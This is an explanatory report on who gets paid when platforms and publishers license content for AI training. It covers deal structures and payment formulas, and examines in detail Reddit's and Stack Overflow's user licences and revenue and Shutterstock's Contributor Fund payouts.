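# Who gets paid when platforms and publishers license content for AI training

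## How licensing money travels from AI developers to creators

AI content licensing is the sale of permission to use writing, images, sound or video to build and run AI systems. The buyers are AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose models learn from enormous amounts of material that people made. For years developers took most of it from the public web without paying, but since 2023 they have also bought some of it. Rob Kelly, who tracks the trade in a newsletter, counted no public deals in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, and a total of 91 by June 2026 (Media and the Machine, *AI Content Licensing Deals*, 2026).

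The seller is usually an intermediary, such as a platform, publisher, stock library or broker, that holds rights to the work of many people. The creators who wrote the posts, took the photographs or reported the stories seldom deal with the developer. The money goes through the intermediary, and what creators receive depends on two contracts, one between the developer and the intermediary and one between the intermediary and the creator. These contracts were signed for different purposes, often years apart.

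### The creator's contract and the developer's licence

An intermediary can sell only the rights it holds. A platform gets them through its terms of service, which let it reuse whatever users post. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, give Reddit and Meta as examples of platforms that require users to grant training rights in order to take part. A stock library gets its rights through contributor agreements with photographers. A newspaper needs no licence from its staff, because US law treats the employer as the author of what employees write on the job, though a union can still bargain for a share. Book authors generally keep their copyright and license it to a publisher, and whether an old publishing contract covers AI training is often disputed.

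Many of these agreements are older than the market for training data. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms have profited from permissive terms that users accepted before ChatGPT existed. Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta have since revised their terms, despite a warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that such changes could count as deceptive. A creator who agreed to broad reuse in 2012 cannot veto a training deal in 2026, and has no claim to payment unless the agreement includes one.

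Developers can take two kinds of licence. A training licence permits the developer to copy content in order to train a model. After training, it is hard to tell how much of the model's ability came from any one article or photograph. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) calls this attribution computationally intractable when a model trains on millions of sources. An access licence permits the developer's product to fetch content when a user asks a question. The product searches the publisher's archive or live feed and passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write its answer, sometimes with a quotation and a link. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Each fetch can be logged, so an access licence can support payment by use, which is hardly possible with a training licence.

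Many contracts cover both training and retrieval, but training is becoming less central. Kelly told the podcast behind The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that by September 2026 it was central to only 40 to 50 percent. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects to pricing access alone. It argues that retrieval is useless without a model that can already write coherent prose, and that developers built that model from publishers' work, so a publisher that charges only for retrieval in effect gives away its contribution to training. The argument also applies to creators, since someone whose old work was used for training and who has published nothing since will earn little from a fee based on what users ask today.

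Most licences are non-exclusive, so an intermediary can license the same archive to several developers. The known terms run from two years (the Associated Press with OpenAI) to six (Shutterstock with OpenAI), according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*. Sellers can also exclude some of their content. News Corp's contract with OpenAI left out its book publisher, HarperCollins, and its news database, Factiva.

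### Forms of payment

The simplest arrangement is a flat fee, paid once for a defined body of material. The academic publisher Wiley received $23m this way for letting a developer train on books it had already published. A recurring fee buys continued access. Dotdash Meredith, the magazine group now trading as People Inc., gets at least $16m a year from OpenAI. Its innovation chief describes its later contract with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal" (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Taylor & Francis combined the two forms in its deal with Microsoft, which included more than $10m up front and recurring payments through 2027.

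A usage fee depends on how the developer's product uses the content. The German publisher Axel Springer received a one-off sum from OpenAI for training and a larger annual fee with a variable part. In the collective scheme that Yahoo joined in November 2026, the amount depends on how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher, so a publisher may earn less when the product only checks a fact against an article (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Some developers offer a percentage of revenue instead. Quartz reports that the AI search company ProRata pays publishers half the revenue from its Gist.AI product, but in September 2026 Kelly believed that those publishers had not yet received any money.

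Some of the compensation is not cash. News Corp's contract with OpenAI, worth more than $250m over five years, includes credits for OpenAI's technology. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in the AI answer that lets users request a quote from a business such as a plumber, which gives Yelp a sales lead. If a newspaper has promised its reporters a fixed percentage of AI revenue, someone has to decide whether software credits and sales leads count as revenue, and the reporters may never learn the decision.

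The form of payment also affects how easily an intermediary can pass money on. A flat fee arrives as a single sum with no record of what each work earned, so the intermediary must invent a rule for dividing it. A usage fee can come with a record of which works were used. Some publishers already insist on usage reports and dashboards, though mainly to strengthen their position in the next negotiation.

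### From a deal to one person's payment

Whatever the form, the amount a creator receives from a deal is the product of three numbers:

creator's payment = deal value × creators' share × the creator's part of the pool

The developer pays the intermediary the deal value. The intermediary passes on a fraction of it, called the creators' share, and each creator receives a fraction of that money, called the creator's part of the pool. If the intermediary sells the same work to several developers, the creator's income is the sum of the payments from all the deals.

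In a hypothetical case, a stock library sells a $25m licence and passes on 20 percent, or $5m, to its photographers. If it divides that pool equally among its 100 million images, a photographer with 500 images gets $25. A newspaper that divided the same pool equally among 400 journalists would pay each of them $12,500, which is 500 times as much even though the creators' share is still 20 percent.

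The share of the licensing fee passed on to contributors hardly matters for the photographer, though arguments about fairness in this market are mostly about that share. Passing on the whole $25m would raise the payment from $25 to $125. The stock library Freepik reportedly sold about 200 million images at two to four cents each, a deal Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list at about $6m. Had Freepik kept nothing, a contributor with 500 images in the set would have received between $10 and $20. The money is spread across so many images that no contract between contributor and library can fix the problem, except by leaving most contributors out.

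The pool can also be divided in different ways. Pro-rata payment, which divides it in proportion to a count of images or uses, is cheap to run but ignores quality. In an economic model by Luo and colleagues, inspired by Shutterstock's Contributor Fund, paying creators according to how much their work improves the AI shifts money to the better creator. Under some conditions, the weaker creator then earns too little to stay on the platform. Jia and colleagues prefer something close to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what they add across every order in which contributors could have joined. This is arguably the fairest of the three methods, but by far the hardest to compute.

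### Why developers pay at all

AI developers pay for material that a web crawler could often still collect for free, partly because nobody knows whether copying for training is legal. In the United States the answer depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission after a judge has weighed four factors, including the effect on the market for the original. Two district courts ruled on the training of language models in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but each limited its ruling to the record in its own case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to address the question. It upheld a finding that the legal research startup Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms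 Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the law as unsettled on November 5.

The lower court in the Ross case counted the threat to Thomson Reuters' opportunities to license its data against the startup, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. If other courts follow, every licence a publisher sells will be evidence of a market in training rights that unpaid copying can damage. A developer that pays some publishers will therefore weaken its defence for copying from the rest without payment, which will encourage more licensing. But the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* refused to count lost training fees as a relevant harm, and the question remains open.

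Developers also pay to avoid lawsuits. Kelly interprets OpenAI's 24 public deals, far more than any other developer's, partly as an attempt to reduce the risk of lawsuits and partly as a way to build goodwill with publishers it will need later. Tobitt's (2026) running list, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, showed Canadian publishers suing Anthropic in November 2026 while other publishers were signing deals. This motive favours sellers who could afford to sue over those, such as individual photographers, whose lawsuits would not be worth paying to avoid. Brookings observes that direct deals go mostly to publishers with national or global brands, and that local newspapers and individual journalists are effectively absent from the market.

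Developers' remaining motive for licensing is to secure a supply of current information. A model cannot answer questions about this morning's news from last year's training data, and a paid feed is more dependable than scraping sites that increasingly block crawlers. Meta has been signing publishers as its assistant, Muse, moves into new countries, since each one brings users who ask about local news, sports and politics. Developers need new reporting continually, which may explain why Kelly's tally of deals involving live access or attribution rose from two in 2023 to 18 in 2025.

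### What the public record shows about creators' shares

Two groups of researchers have reviewed the public deals and noted whether creators get a share. Jia and colleagues listed 73 deals from announcements, press reports and company filings, and coded them for revenue sharing, among other features. Sixteen had a disclosed price. Six were coded as revenue sharing, and only one of those had a disclosed figure, $2,500. The researchers compared this with $677.3m for the other disclosed deals and concluded that documented royalties to creators round to zero.

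The appendix lists $2,500 as HarperCollins's price per book, citing a news report that authors would receive that amount for each title. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record the full price as $5,000 a title, split evenly between author and publisher. The comparison therefore sets one author's half of the fee for one book against the total value of 15 corporate contracts, without accounting for the number of books licensed. If 1,000 authors had accepted for one book each, they would have received $2.5m, or about 0.4 percent of $677.3m, and it would take some 27,000 books to reach a tenth of that total. The authors' share is probably still small, but the comparison does not establish that it is zero.

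The $677.3m total is the sum of the appendix's entries, using the low end of any range. It mixes periods, counting all five years of News Corp's $250m but only one year of Google's payments to Reddit. Counting one year of News Corp instead would reduce the total to $477.3m. Four of the 73 entries are disputes in litigation, including the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI, and the researchers mark five more only as unclear.

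The coding of revenue sharing both overcounts and undercounts deals that pay creators. Two of the six deals coded as sharing revenue, those of Perplexity and ProRata, share it with news publishers, who are themselves intermediaries. The other four benefit individuals: Adobe's stock contributors, ElevenLabs' voice actors, Mubert's musicians and HarperCollins' authors. Shutterstock's and *Le Monde*'s deals are not coded as sharing, although Shutterstock runs a fund for contributors and *Le Monde*'s journalists have a right to a quarter of the money. The method makes such gaps likely because announcements describe what the developer and the intermediary agreed, while a creator's right to a share is normally in the intermediary's contract with the creator, which isn't announced.

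In a study first published in October 2025, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined a shorter list of 24 major deals and recorded that the original creator got paid in seven. They write that the other 17 reward only intermediaries, but they are more cautious in their table.

| Creator paid? | Deals | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 7 | HarperCollins, *Le Monde*, SourceAudio, Audius and independent labels, two purchases of creators' video, Mercor |
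| No | 9 | News Corp, Reddit, Dotdash Meredith, Wiley, Freepik, Planet Labs, Tempus, Curiosity Stream, *New York Times* |
| Unclear | 3 | Taylor & Francis, Universal and Warner's music catalogues, Chegg |
| Partial | 1 | Shutterstock |
| Variable | 1 | Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI |
| Not applicable | 2 | LAION and Common Crawl (free datasets), Salesforce's purchase of Informatica |
| Yes, through a class settlement | 1 | Authors and Anthropic |

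Only nine of the 17 are a plain "No". The two corporate transactions, the free datasets and the legal settlement are not content licences. Of the remaining 20 deals, seven paid creators, nine did not and four are partial or unknown. Between 35 and 55 percent therefore paid creators something, a good deal more than a reader of the headline would guess. Kazlauskas also has a stake, because she runs Vana, a startup through which people pool their personal data for AI training, and a market that shuts creators out strengthens the case for such pools.

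Counting deals, however, makes the market look better for creators than it is, because the deals that pay them are mostly small. SourceAudio's was worth $10m over several years, and one of the video purchases was worth about $5m. The "No" row includes News Corp's $250m deal and a $200m sale of patient data by the health company Tempus. Mercor is larger, with annual revenue running at about $450m, but it pays experts by the hour to produce new training material, which is closer to wages than to a licence fee.

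Comparing the two lists shows roughly how much of the supposedly unshared money is in doubt. Jia and colleagues' total of $677.3m includes $100m from Shutterstock, whose deals Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark "Partial", and $10m from the Taylor & Francis contract with Microsoft, which they mark "Unclear". Together these make up about a sixth of the total, and another $65m from Taylor & Francis is probably in doubt too.

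These are only the deals that someone chose to make public. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that confidentiality prevents them from publishing non-public terms, even when they know them.

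## Reddit and Stack Overflow, which sell posts written for free

Reddit is a network of discussion forums, called subreddits, on subjects from home repair to divorce. Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer one another's technical questions. Volunteers write the posts on both sites and do most of the moderating. Both companies have sold AI developers access to those posts since early 2024, and neither shares any of the licensing money with the people who wrote them. Because users receive nothing however large the deal, its size matters only for judging what they could have received under other terms.

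### What Reddit's users agree to

Users grant Reddit a "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable" licence under section 5 of its user agreement, in the version that took effect on July 1, 2026. Saltman quotes the clause in *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop*, an article on the website of a company that sells a tool for deleting posts. The company profits when users are alarmed, but the wording is Reddit's own.

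"Royalty-free" means that Reddit owes the author nothing, however much it earns from a post. "Sublicensable" means that Reddit can pass its permission on to a developer such as Google without asking the author. Because the licence is perpetual and irrevocable, closing an account does not end it. The agreement now also lists AI training as a permitted use, so users can hardly argue that they agreed only to have their posts displayed.

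Most of Reddit's licence terms are more than ten years old. The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content*, published over a decade ago, quoted a version in which the licence was already royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable, and warned readers that Reddit could use their posts commercially.

Users keep the copyright in their posts. Since the licence is non-exclusive, they can also publish or sell the same posts elsewhere, though hardly anyone would buy one person's comments. In the United States only the owner of an exclusive right can sue for copyright infringement, so Reddit cannot bring a copyright claim over posts it only has permission to use. When it sued Anthropic in June 2025 for training the Claude models on Reddit posts without a licence, it relied on state-law claims such as breach of contract. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, and in March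 2026 a judge sent it back to state court. In October 2025 Reddit also sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping firms, accusing them of taking Reddit content from Google's search results. Users have no contractual claim to any damages Reddit wins in either case.

Reddit's licensing deals cover everything users post except private messages and posts in private communities. Reddit offers no setting that keeps a public post out of the deals, so an author who wants to exclude one has to delete it.

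### Whether deletion reaches the buyer

Reddit published its first Public Content Policy in May 2024, between its Google and OpenAI deals. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that companies should pay for data through "bespoke" arrangements, according to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024). Buyers may not use the data to build a competitor to Reddit, identify users for background checks or train AI that produces spam, and they may not archive posts that users have deleted. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) adds that licensees may not use deleted posts or comments at all, or make users' content available to law enforcement.

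Reddit says that when a user deletes a post, it removes the post from its own site and notifies licensees "in real-time" through compliance tools built into the deals. Their contracts then require them to stop using and displaying the post, and Reddit can cut off a partner that it believes is ignoring deletions.

Deleting a post does not affect a model that has already finished training on it. When the policy came out, Pixel Envy's *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* asked whether anyone could really disentangle a deleted post from training data, and Reddit does not claim to have a way. Deletion also does not affect copies held by scrapers or other people's replies that quote the post. Saltman tells readers that deleted posts "are out of every future LLM training run", but that is true only for licensees that comply, and neither the user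 nor Reddit can easily inspect a developer's training set to check.

How much the rule matters depends on how often people delete their posts. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) found that users of three large advice subreddits deleted roughly half of their submissions, most of them within the first day or week. In 30 interviews, some Redditors said they did not want the wider internet to see what they had written. The deletion rate is probably lower elsewhere, because people use these forums to describe their marriages and family quarrels. A developer that waited a week before copying new posts into its training data would avoid most of the posts that get deleted, even without notices from Reddit, while one that copies a live feed relies on those notices to know what to remove.

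Reddit users can refuse to have their posts licensed for AI training only by deleting them. Deleting a post earns them nothing and also takes it away from the readers it was written for.

### What AI developers pay Reddit

Reddit's licensing business became public shortly before its initial public offering. On February 16, 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Is Said to Sign AI Content Licensing Deal Ahead of IPO* reported a contract worth about $60m a year with a large AI company that its sources did not name. Days later, Reuters identified the buyer as Google, as 404 Media noted.

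Google's licence from Reddit covers both training and access. By Reddit's description, quoted by 9to5Mac, Google gets structured access to existing posts and a continuing supply of new ones through Reddit's data interface. Google can show the posts in its products, and the deal also gives it "more efficient ways to train models".

In the prospectus for its share sale, Reddit reported data licensing contracts signed in January 2024 and worth a total of $203m over terms of two to three years. It expected at least $66.4m of that as revenue in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Reddit had received little of the $203m when it published the figure. If the Google contract is one of these, as the dates suggest, it accounts for $120m of the total over two years or $180m over three.

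OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit in May 2024, about a week after Reddit published its content policy. The price is undisclosed. The deal also made OpenAI an advertising partner of Reddit, and Reddit would report any money OpenAI spends on ads as advertising revenue.

Reddit does not report licensing income separately. It includes it in "other revenue", along with income from sources such as paid memberships. The table is based on quarterly results compiled in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Saltman, PPC Land and Rijo, 2026).

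| Quarter | Other revenue | Share of Reddit's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $34m | 8.6% |
| Q2 2025 | $35m | 7.0% |
| Q3 2025 | $36m | 6.2% |
| Q4 2025 | $36m | 5.0% |
| Q1 2026 | $39m | 5.9% |
| Q2 2026 | $43m | 5.3% |
| Q3 2026 | $48m | 5.4% |

This revenue grew 35 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 percent a year earlier. It is still small compared with advertising revenue, which was $847m in the same quarter.

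Reddit may soon lose part of its licensing income. In July 2026 Insider Monkey, an investment site, reported that Reddit might give up Google's $60m a year because Google's AI answers were taking its visitors. Huffman complained that month that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*). The two companies have not disclosed whether they have renewed the contract. Reddit's "other" revenue kept rising through September, which would be surprising if it had lost $15m a quarter, so Google was probably still paying. A contract signed in January 2024 for at most three years would end by January 2027, so the companies would be deciding about now.

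Reddit might refuse because the contract could be losing it money. Rijo reports that logged-in and app users account for more than 80 percent of what Reddit earns from its audience. Everyone else, including most people who arrive from a search engine, therefore brings in less than about $170m of advertising a quarter. If Google's summaries cost Reddit more than roughly a tenth of that, the contract loses money. This assumes the visitors would come back if the contract ended, but they might not, since Google could go on summarising whatever it can find.

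Reddit has been closing off ways to get its posts without a licence. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that the company planned to retire its RSS feeds, which let outside software follow new posts, in November 2026 and to shut its legacy public data interface by March 2027, while keeping its existing agreements. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit also said it would start testing a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. These steps should make a licence more valuable to a developer. They also mean that fewer strangers will find helpful answers, though reaching strangers is many contributors' reward for writing them.

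### What it comes to per user

At the third-quarter rate, Reddit's other revenue comes to $192m a year. Divided equally, that would give each of its 130.3 million daily users about $1.47 a year, or each of its roughly 515 million weekly users 37 cents. At the second quarter's rate of $43m a quarter, the amounts would be $1.32 and 33 cents.

These figures are upper bounds on the licensing fees, because the revenue line includes other income. Saltman calls it "almost entirely licensing", and that seems about right. In 2023, before the big contracts, Reddit earned about $16m from everything except advertising, around 2 percent of its $804m revenue. If that income has stayed the same, licensing now brings in about $176m a year, or $1.35 per daily user. The per-user figure would be lower still if it counted the people who wrote much of the archive and have since left, because they supplied part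 of what Google and OpenAI bought. It could be higher only if some of OpenAI's advertising spending is really payment for data.

Saltman instead divides the money by the number of posts and comments. Users added some 2.2 billion between January and June 2025, which suggests around 4.3 billion for the whole year. Other revenue that year was $140m, or roughly three cents per post or comment. The true price is lower because the buyers also got the archive.

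Reddit pays some users through its Contributor Program, which began in 2023. Readers buy virtual gold and award it to posts they like, and the users who wrote those posts can exchange it for cash. The program pays users nothing when AI developers use their posts or when chatbots draw on them in answers.

### Stack Overflow's open licence

Stack Overflow signed deals with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI that May, both for undisclosed prices. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* reports that OpenAI gets access to the site's data interface and developers' feedback, and in return helps Stack Overflow with its own AI products. In OpenAI's announcement, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the collection at more than 59 million questions and answers.

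Stack Overflow's contributors are in quite a different legal position from Reddit's users. Their posts carry a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that allows anyone to copy and adapt the text, even commercially, as long as they credit the author and release any adaptation under the same terms. An AI developer that met those conditions could therefore take the text for free, and Stack Overflow cannot sell exclusive rights to it.

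Stack Overflow can sell a fast, well-organised feed, with votes and other signals of which answers are good, and some assurance that it will not sue the buyer. It has also tried to make the free data less attractive. In July 2024 it took over the hosting of its regular public data files and asked people downloading them to agree not to use them to train a language model. Some users objected that the open licence does not allow it to add such a restriction.

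The law is unsettled on whether a developer that trains on the posts must credit their authors. The conditions of a Creative Commons licence apply only to uses that need the copyright owner's permission, so if training is fair use in the United States, the developer need not give credit. If it is not, the developer must give credit but can hardly trace to whom after training. A product that fetches an answer can identify the page it came from. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would credit the Stack Overflow community, but the licence requires credit to the individual author.

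### The protest of May 2024

When OpenAI's deal with Stack Overflow became public, some users tried to withdraw their work. Stack Overflow's moderators treat posts as part of a collective work that users may delete only in exceptional cases, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024). So users replaced their answers with protest messages. One of them said that moderators restored the text within an hour and suspended the account for seven days, ITPro reported.

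It is hard to tell how many people did this. Tom's Hardware ran a headline about users banned "en masse", but the coverage focuses on a few individual accounts, above all that of Ben, a game designer at Epic Games. Tom's Hardware also considered the site to be within its rights, which is probably correct, because a Creative Commons licence is irrevocable and lets anyone republish an earlier version of a text. The protesters had accepted these terms so that other programmers could reuse their answers, and the same terms allowed the site to restore the answers.

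Stack Overflow's users have a stronger claim to credit than Reddit's but less power to withdraw their posts. When a Reddit user deletes a comment, Google's contract requires it to respond, whereas Stack Overflow suspends users who deface answers. The Stack Overflow protesters wanted credit, among other things, and several asked why ChatGPT could not cite the answers it drew on.

### Why people stopped posting

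The number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell from about 200,000 a month at the site's peak, around 2014, to a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. Most of the evidence points to chatbots as the cause, rather than the licensing deals.

The best evidence that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow comes from a 2024 paper in PNAS Nexus by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less: Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to it, and mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to the other sites. The fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages. Readers' votes gave no sign that the quality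 of the remaining posts had changed.

Those six months ended in May 2023, nine months before Stack Overflow signed with Google, so the deals cannot have caused that decline. Any anger users felt that OpenAI had already taken their answers without paying was probably not the main reason either. AI developers had also scraped the mathematics forums, some of which belong to the same company and carry the same licence, but people did not leave those forums at a similar rate.

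Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen reached a compatible result in the journal Scientific Reports, also in 2024. They found that visits and questions at Stack Overflow fell, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well, while developers' communities on Reddit showed no decline. They suggest that people go to Reddit for company as well as for answers. Burtch and colleagues found that the loss at Stack Overflow was concentrated among newer users, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar falls among experienced and inexperienced ones. The difference matters because losing beginners mainly reduces the number of easy questions, while losing experts reduces the supply of answers that AI developers would pay for.

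The effect of the deals since May 2024 is much harder to measure. Chatbots became far better at programming over the same period, and the number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling slowly before ChatGPT, perhaps because so many common ones had been answered. A protest should show up as a sudden drop in posting in May 2024 among people with many highly rated answers, who had the most to withdraw. Any such drop would be small compared with the fall in questions, since people who have asked a chatbot have no reason to post. Unsplash, a free photo site that released some of its contributors' images for AI research, provides a clearer test of how people respond to such use.

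### Whether the platforms owe their users a share

The platforms can reasonably argue that they already compensate users with a free service, and that somebody has to pay for the servers, the software and the staff who deal with abuse. Chandrasekar argued in 2023 that AI companies should pay sites like Stack Overflow so that the sites could reinvest in their communities.

The argument is stronger for Stack Overflow than for Reddit. Stack Overflow cut 28 percent of its staff in October 2023 while its traffic was falling, and licence fees may help keep its archive online. Reddit doesn't need the fees to stay online. Its gross margin was 91.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so the direct costs of running the service were about $76m, and advertising revenue was eleven times that. Its net income for the quarter was $283.3m. If it had given users all $48m of its other revenue, it would still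 have made around $235m.

The platforms also have good reasons not to pay every user. Each of 130 million people would get $1.47, and because most are pseudonymous and many live abroad, identity checks, tax forms and transfer fees would use up much of the money. Paying per post would also invite spam, including posts written by AI, and so lower the quality of the posts that developers are buying.

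They are weaker reasons for Reddit to keep everything, because an average over all daily users is a poor guide to what the people who do most of the writing contribute. Somebody who writes ten comments a day produces 3,650 a year, which would be worth about $110 at Saltman's three cents each. If the most active 1 percent of daily users supplied half of the value, an invented but plausible figure for an online forum, each would be due about $74 a year. Neither amount is enough to live on, but both are large enough to be worth sending and are about what many stock photographers could hope for.

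Moderators have the clearest case for payment. They remove the spam and abuse that would make the posts worthless as data, and Reddit does not pay them. Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor estimated in 2022 that Reddit's moderators together worked 466 hours a day, which at $20 an hour comes to $3.4m a year. That is less than 2 percent of what Reddit currently reports as "other revenue". The estimate is a minimum, based on the actions that Reddit's software logs, and the site has grown since. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, it would be less than a fifth of that revenue.

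Reddit could also identify the people to pay. Before its share sale in March 2024, it invited some users and moderators to buy stock at the offer price, ranking them by karma, the score produced by other users' votes, and by the number of moderating actions they had taken. The offer let them invest their own money and did not give them a share of the licensing income, but Reddit could use a similar ranking to divide a pool of that income.

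## Shutterstock, Adobe Stock and Getty Images, which pay contributors a share or a bonus

Stock libraries already run the kind of pool Reddit could set up. They sell licences to ready-made photographs, illustrations and video clips, mostly to advertisers, designers and publishers. The contributors who upload the work earn a royalty when customers license it, so the libraries have their payment details and a record of what sells. To pay contributors for AI training, the libraries need only a rule for dividing the money.

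Three of the largest stock libraries pay contributors in different ways. Shutterstock gives them a fixed percentage of what AI developers pay for its datasets. Adobe trains its own image generator on Adobe Stock and pays contributors a yearly bonus, the size of which it decides. Getty Images pays them a percentage of the income from its own generator, and also licenses pictures to outside companies on terms it has not published.

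### How Shutterstock's Contributor Fund works

Shutterstock began selling datasets in July 2021. These are collections of images, videos, 3D models or music that it puts together for companies training AI models. They come with metadata, meaning the descriptions, keywords and categories that contributors entered when they uploaded the work, and sometimes the location of a photograph or the age, gender and ethnicity of the people in it. OpenAI and the electronics company LG were early partners, announced in October and November 2022. Buyers may use the material only to train models, and may not publish it or put it in an advertisement.

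On a help page for contributors, in a version dated October 2024, Shutterstock describes how the money reaches them:

1. A buyer licenses a dataset, and Shutterstock records every item in it in an internal database.
2. Shutterstock sets aside for contributors an average of 20 percent of the revenue it receives.
3. It divides that money in proportion to the volume of content and metadata each contributor has in the dataset.
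4. It puts the money into a collective fund, together with earnings from AI-generated images that customers download from its site, and pays out when the fund has grown large enough.

Shutterstock calls the 20 percent an "average corporate royalty rate", which suggests that it pays the same share on datasets as it pays on average for ordinary sales. The help page gives no payment dates, but TurboSquid, a library of 3D models whose content Shutterstock also uses in datasets, tells its contributors to expect a payment every three to six months. Shutterstock first paid out earnings from the OpenAI datasets in the last quarter of 2022.

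Suppose a developer pays $10m for a dataset of 200 million images. The contributors' pool is $2m, or one cent per image, and a photographer with 5,000 images in the dataset gets $50.

The photographer sees only the $50, in a column of the earnings summary. To check it, they would need to know what the buyer paid, how many items the dataset contained and how many of those were theirs. Shutterstock has these numbers but doesn't show them to contributors. The people in the photographs have no share in the fund, though their age and ethnicity may be part of what the buyer gets.

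Shutterstock contributors could not opt out of its datasets until January 2023, 18 months after it started selling them. Until then, Shutterstock relied on a clause in its contributor terms that lets it develop new features and products. Since August 2024, contributors have had separate settings for images and videos. Opting out applies only to future datasets, so buyers keep what they already have. Unless contributors opt out, any work Shutterstock accepts for its ordinary marketplace also becomes available for datasets.

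### What contributors have received from Shutterstock

The best evidence on payments comes from Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer who asked 58 others how much Shutterstock's fund had paid them in May 2023 and how many images were in their portfolios. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* reports that the median payment was $0.0069 per image and the average $0.0078. The median portfolio was 2,112 images, which would earn about $15 at the median rate. Kneschke understood that Shutterstock would pay twice a year.

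The photographer with the highest rate received $0.0378 per image on a portfolio of 1,480 images, or about $56. A portfolio of 6,343 images, the average in the sample, would have earned $49 at the average rate. Buyers presumably took a larger share of the small portfolio, or took the same pictures for several datasets. A contributor's earnings therefore depend on how many of their images are in datasets and how often, and contributors can't see either figure.

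Kneschke multiplied the median rate by the 615 million images then in Shutterstock's library and estimated that it had paid out about $4.24m. The average rate gives $4.8m. Both estimates are rough, because the photographers who answered his questions were not a random sample and the library included collections that Shutterstock keeps out of datasets. If the estimates are about right and nearly all the money came from datasets, Shutterstock had received between $21m and $24m from the data licences that payment covered. Kneschke thought two-thirds of a cent per image, twice a year, was not fair compensation.

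Nobody seems to have published a comparable sample since. The only other guide to the size of the payments is Shutterstock's accounts, which combine data licensing with advertising (including on Giphy, the animated-image site) and studio production in a line named Data, Distribution and Services. Shutterstock (2026) attributed the line's growth in 2025 mainly to sales of metadata, the term its accounts use for these data deals. The last column of the table shows 20 percent of the line, which is roughly the most that datasets can have added to the Contributor Fund.

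| Quarter | Data, Distribution and Services revenue | 20 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $39.7m | $7.9m |
| Q2 2025 | $67.2m | $13.4m |
| Q3 2025 | $65.7m | $13.1m |
| Q4 2025 | $30.7m | $6.1m |
| Q1 2026 | $21.0m | $4.2m |
| Q2 2026 | $56.1m | $11.2m |
| Q3 2026 | $15.8m | $3.2m |

The latest figure comes from *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing. The revenue line that includes datasets came to $203.3m for all of 2025, so datasets can have added at most about $40.7m to the fund. That would be 6.6 cents for each of 615 million images, or $140 for a portfolio of 2,112. The real amount must be lower, because the line includes other businesses and contributors of video and music also share the fund.

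Revenue in the best of these quarters was more than four times that in the worst. Shutterstock (2026) warns that it can vary with the timing of deliveries, so a single large dataset can raise revenue in one quarter and leave it low in the next. Timing probably does not explain everything, though, because this revenue line brought in $92.9m over the first nine months of 2026, 46 percent less than the $172.6m it brought in over the same months of 2025. In March Shutterstock (2026) had announced an expansion of its training datasets and described data licensing as "rapidly growing".

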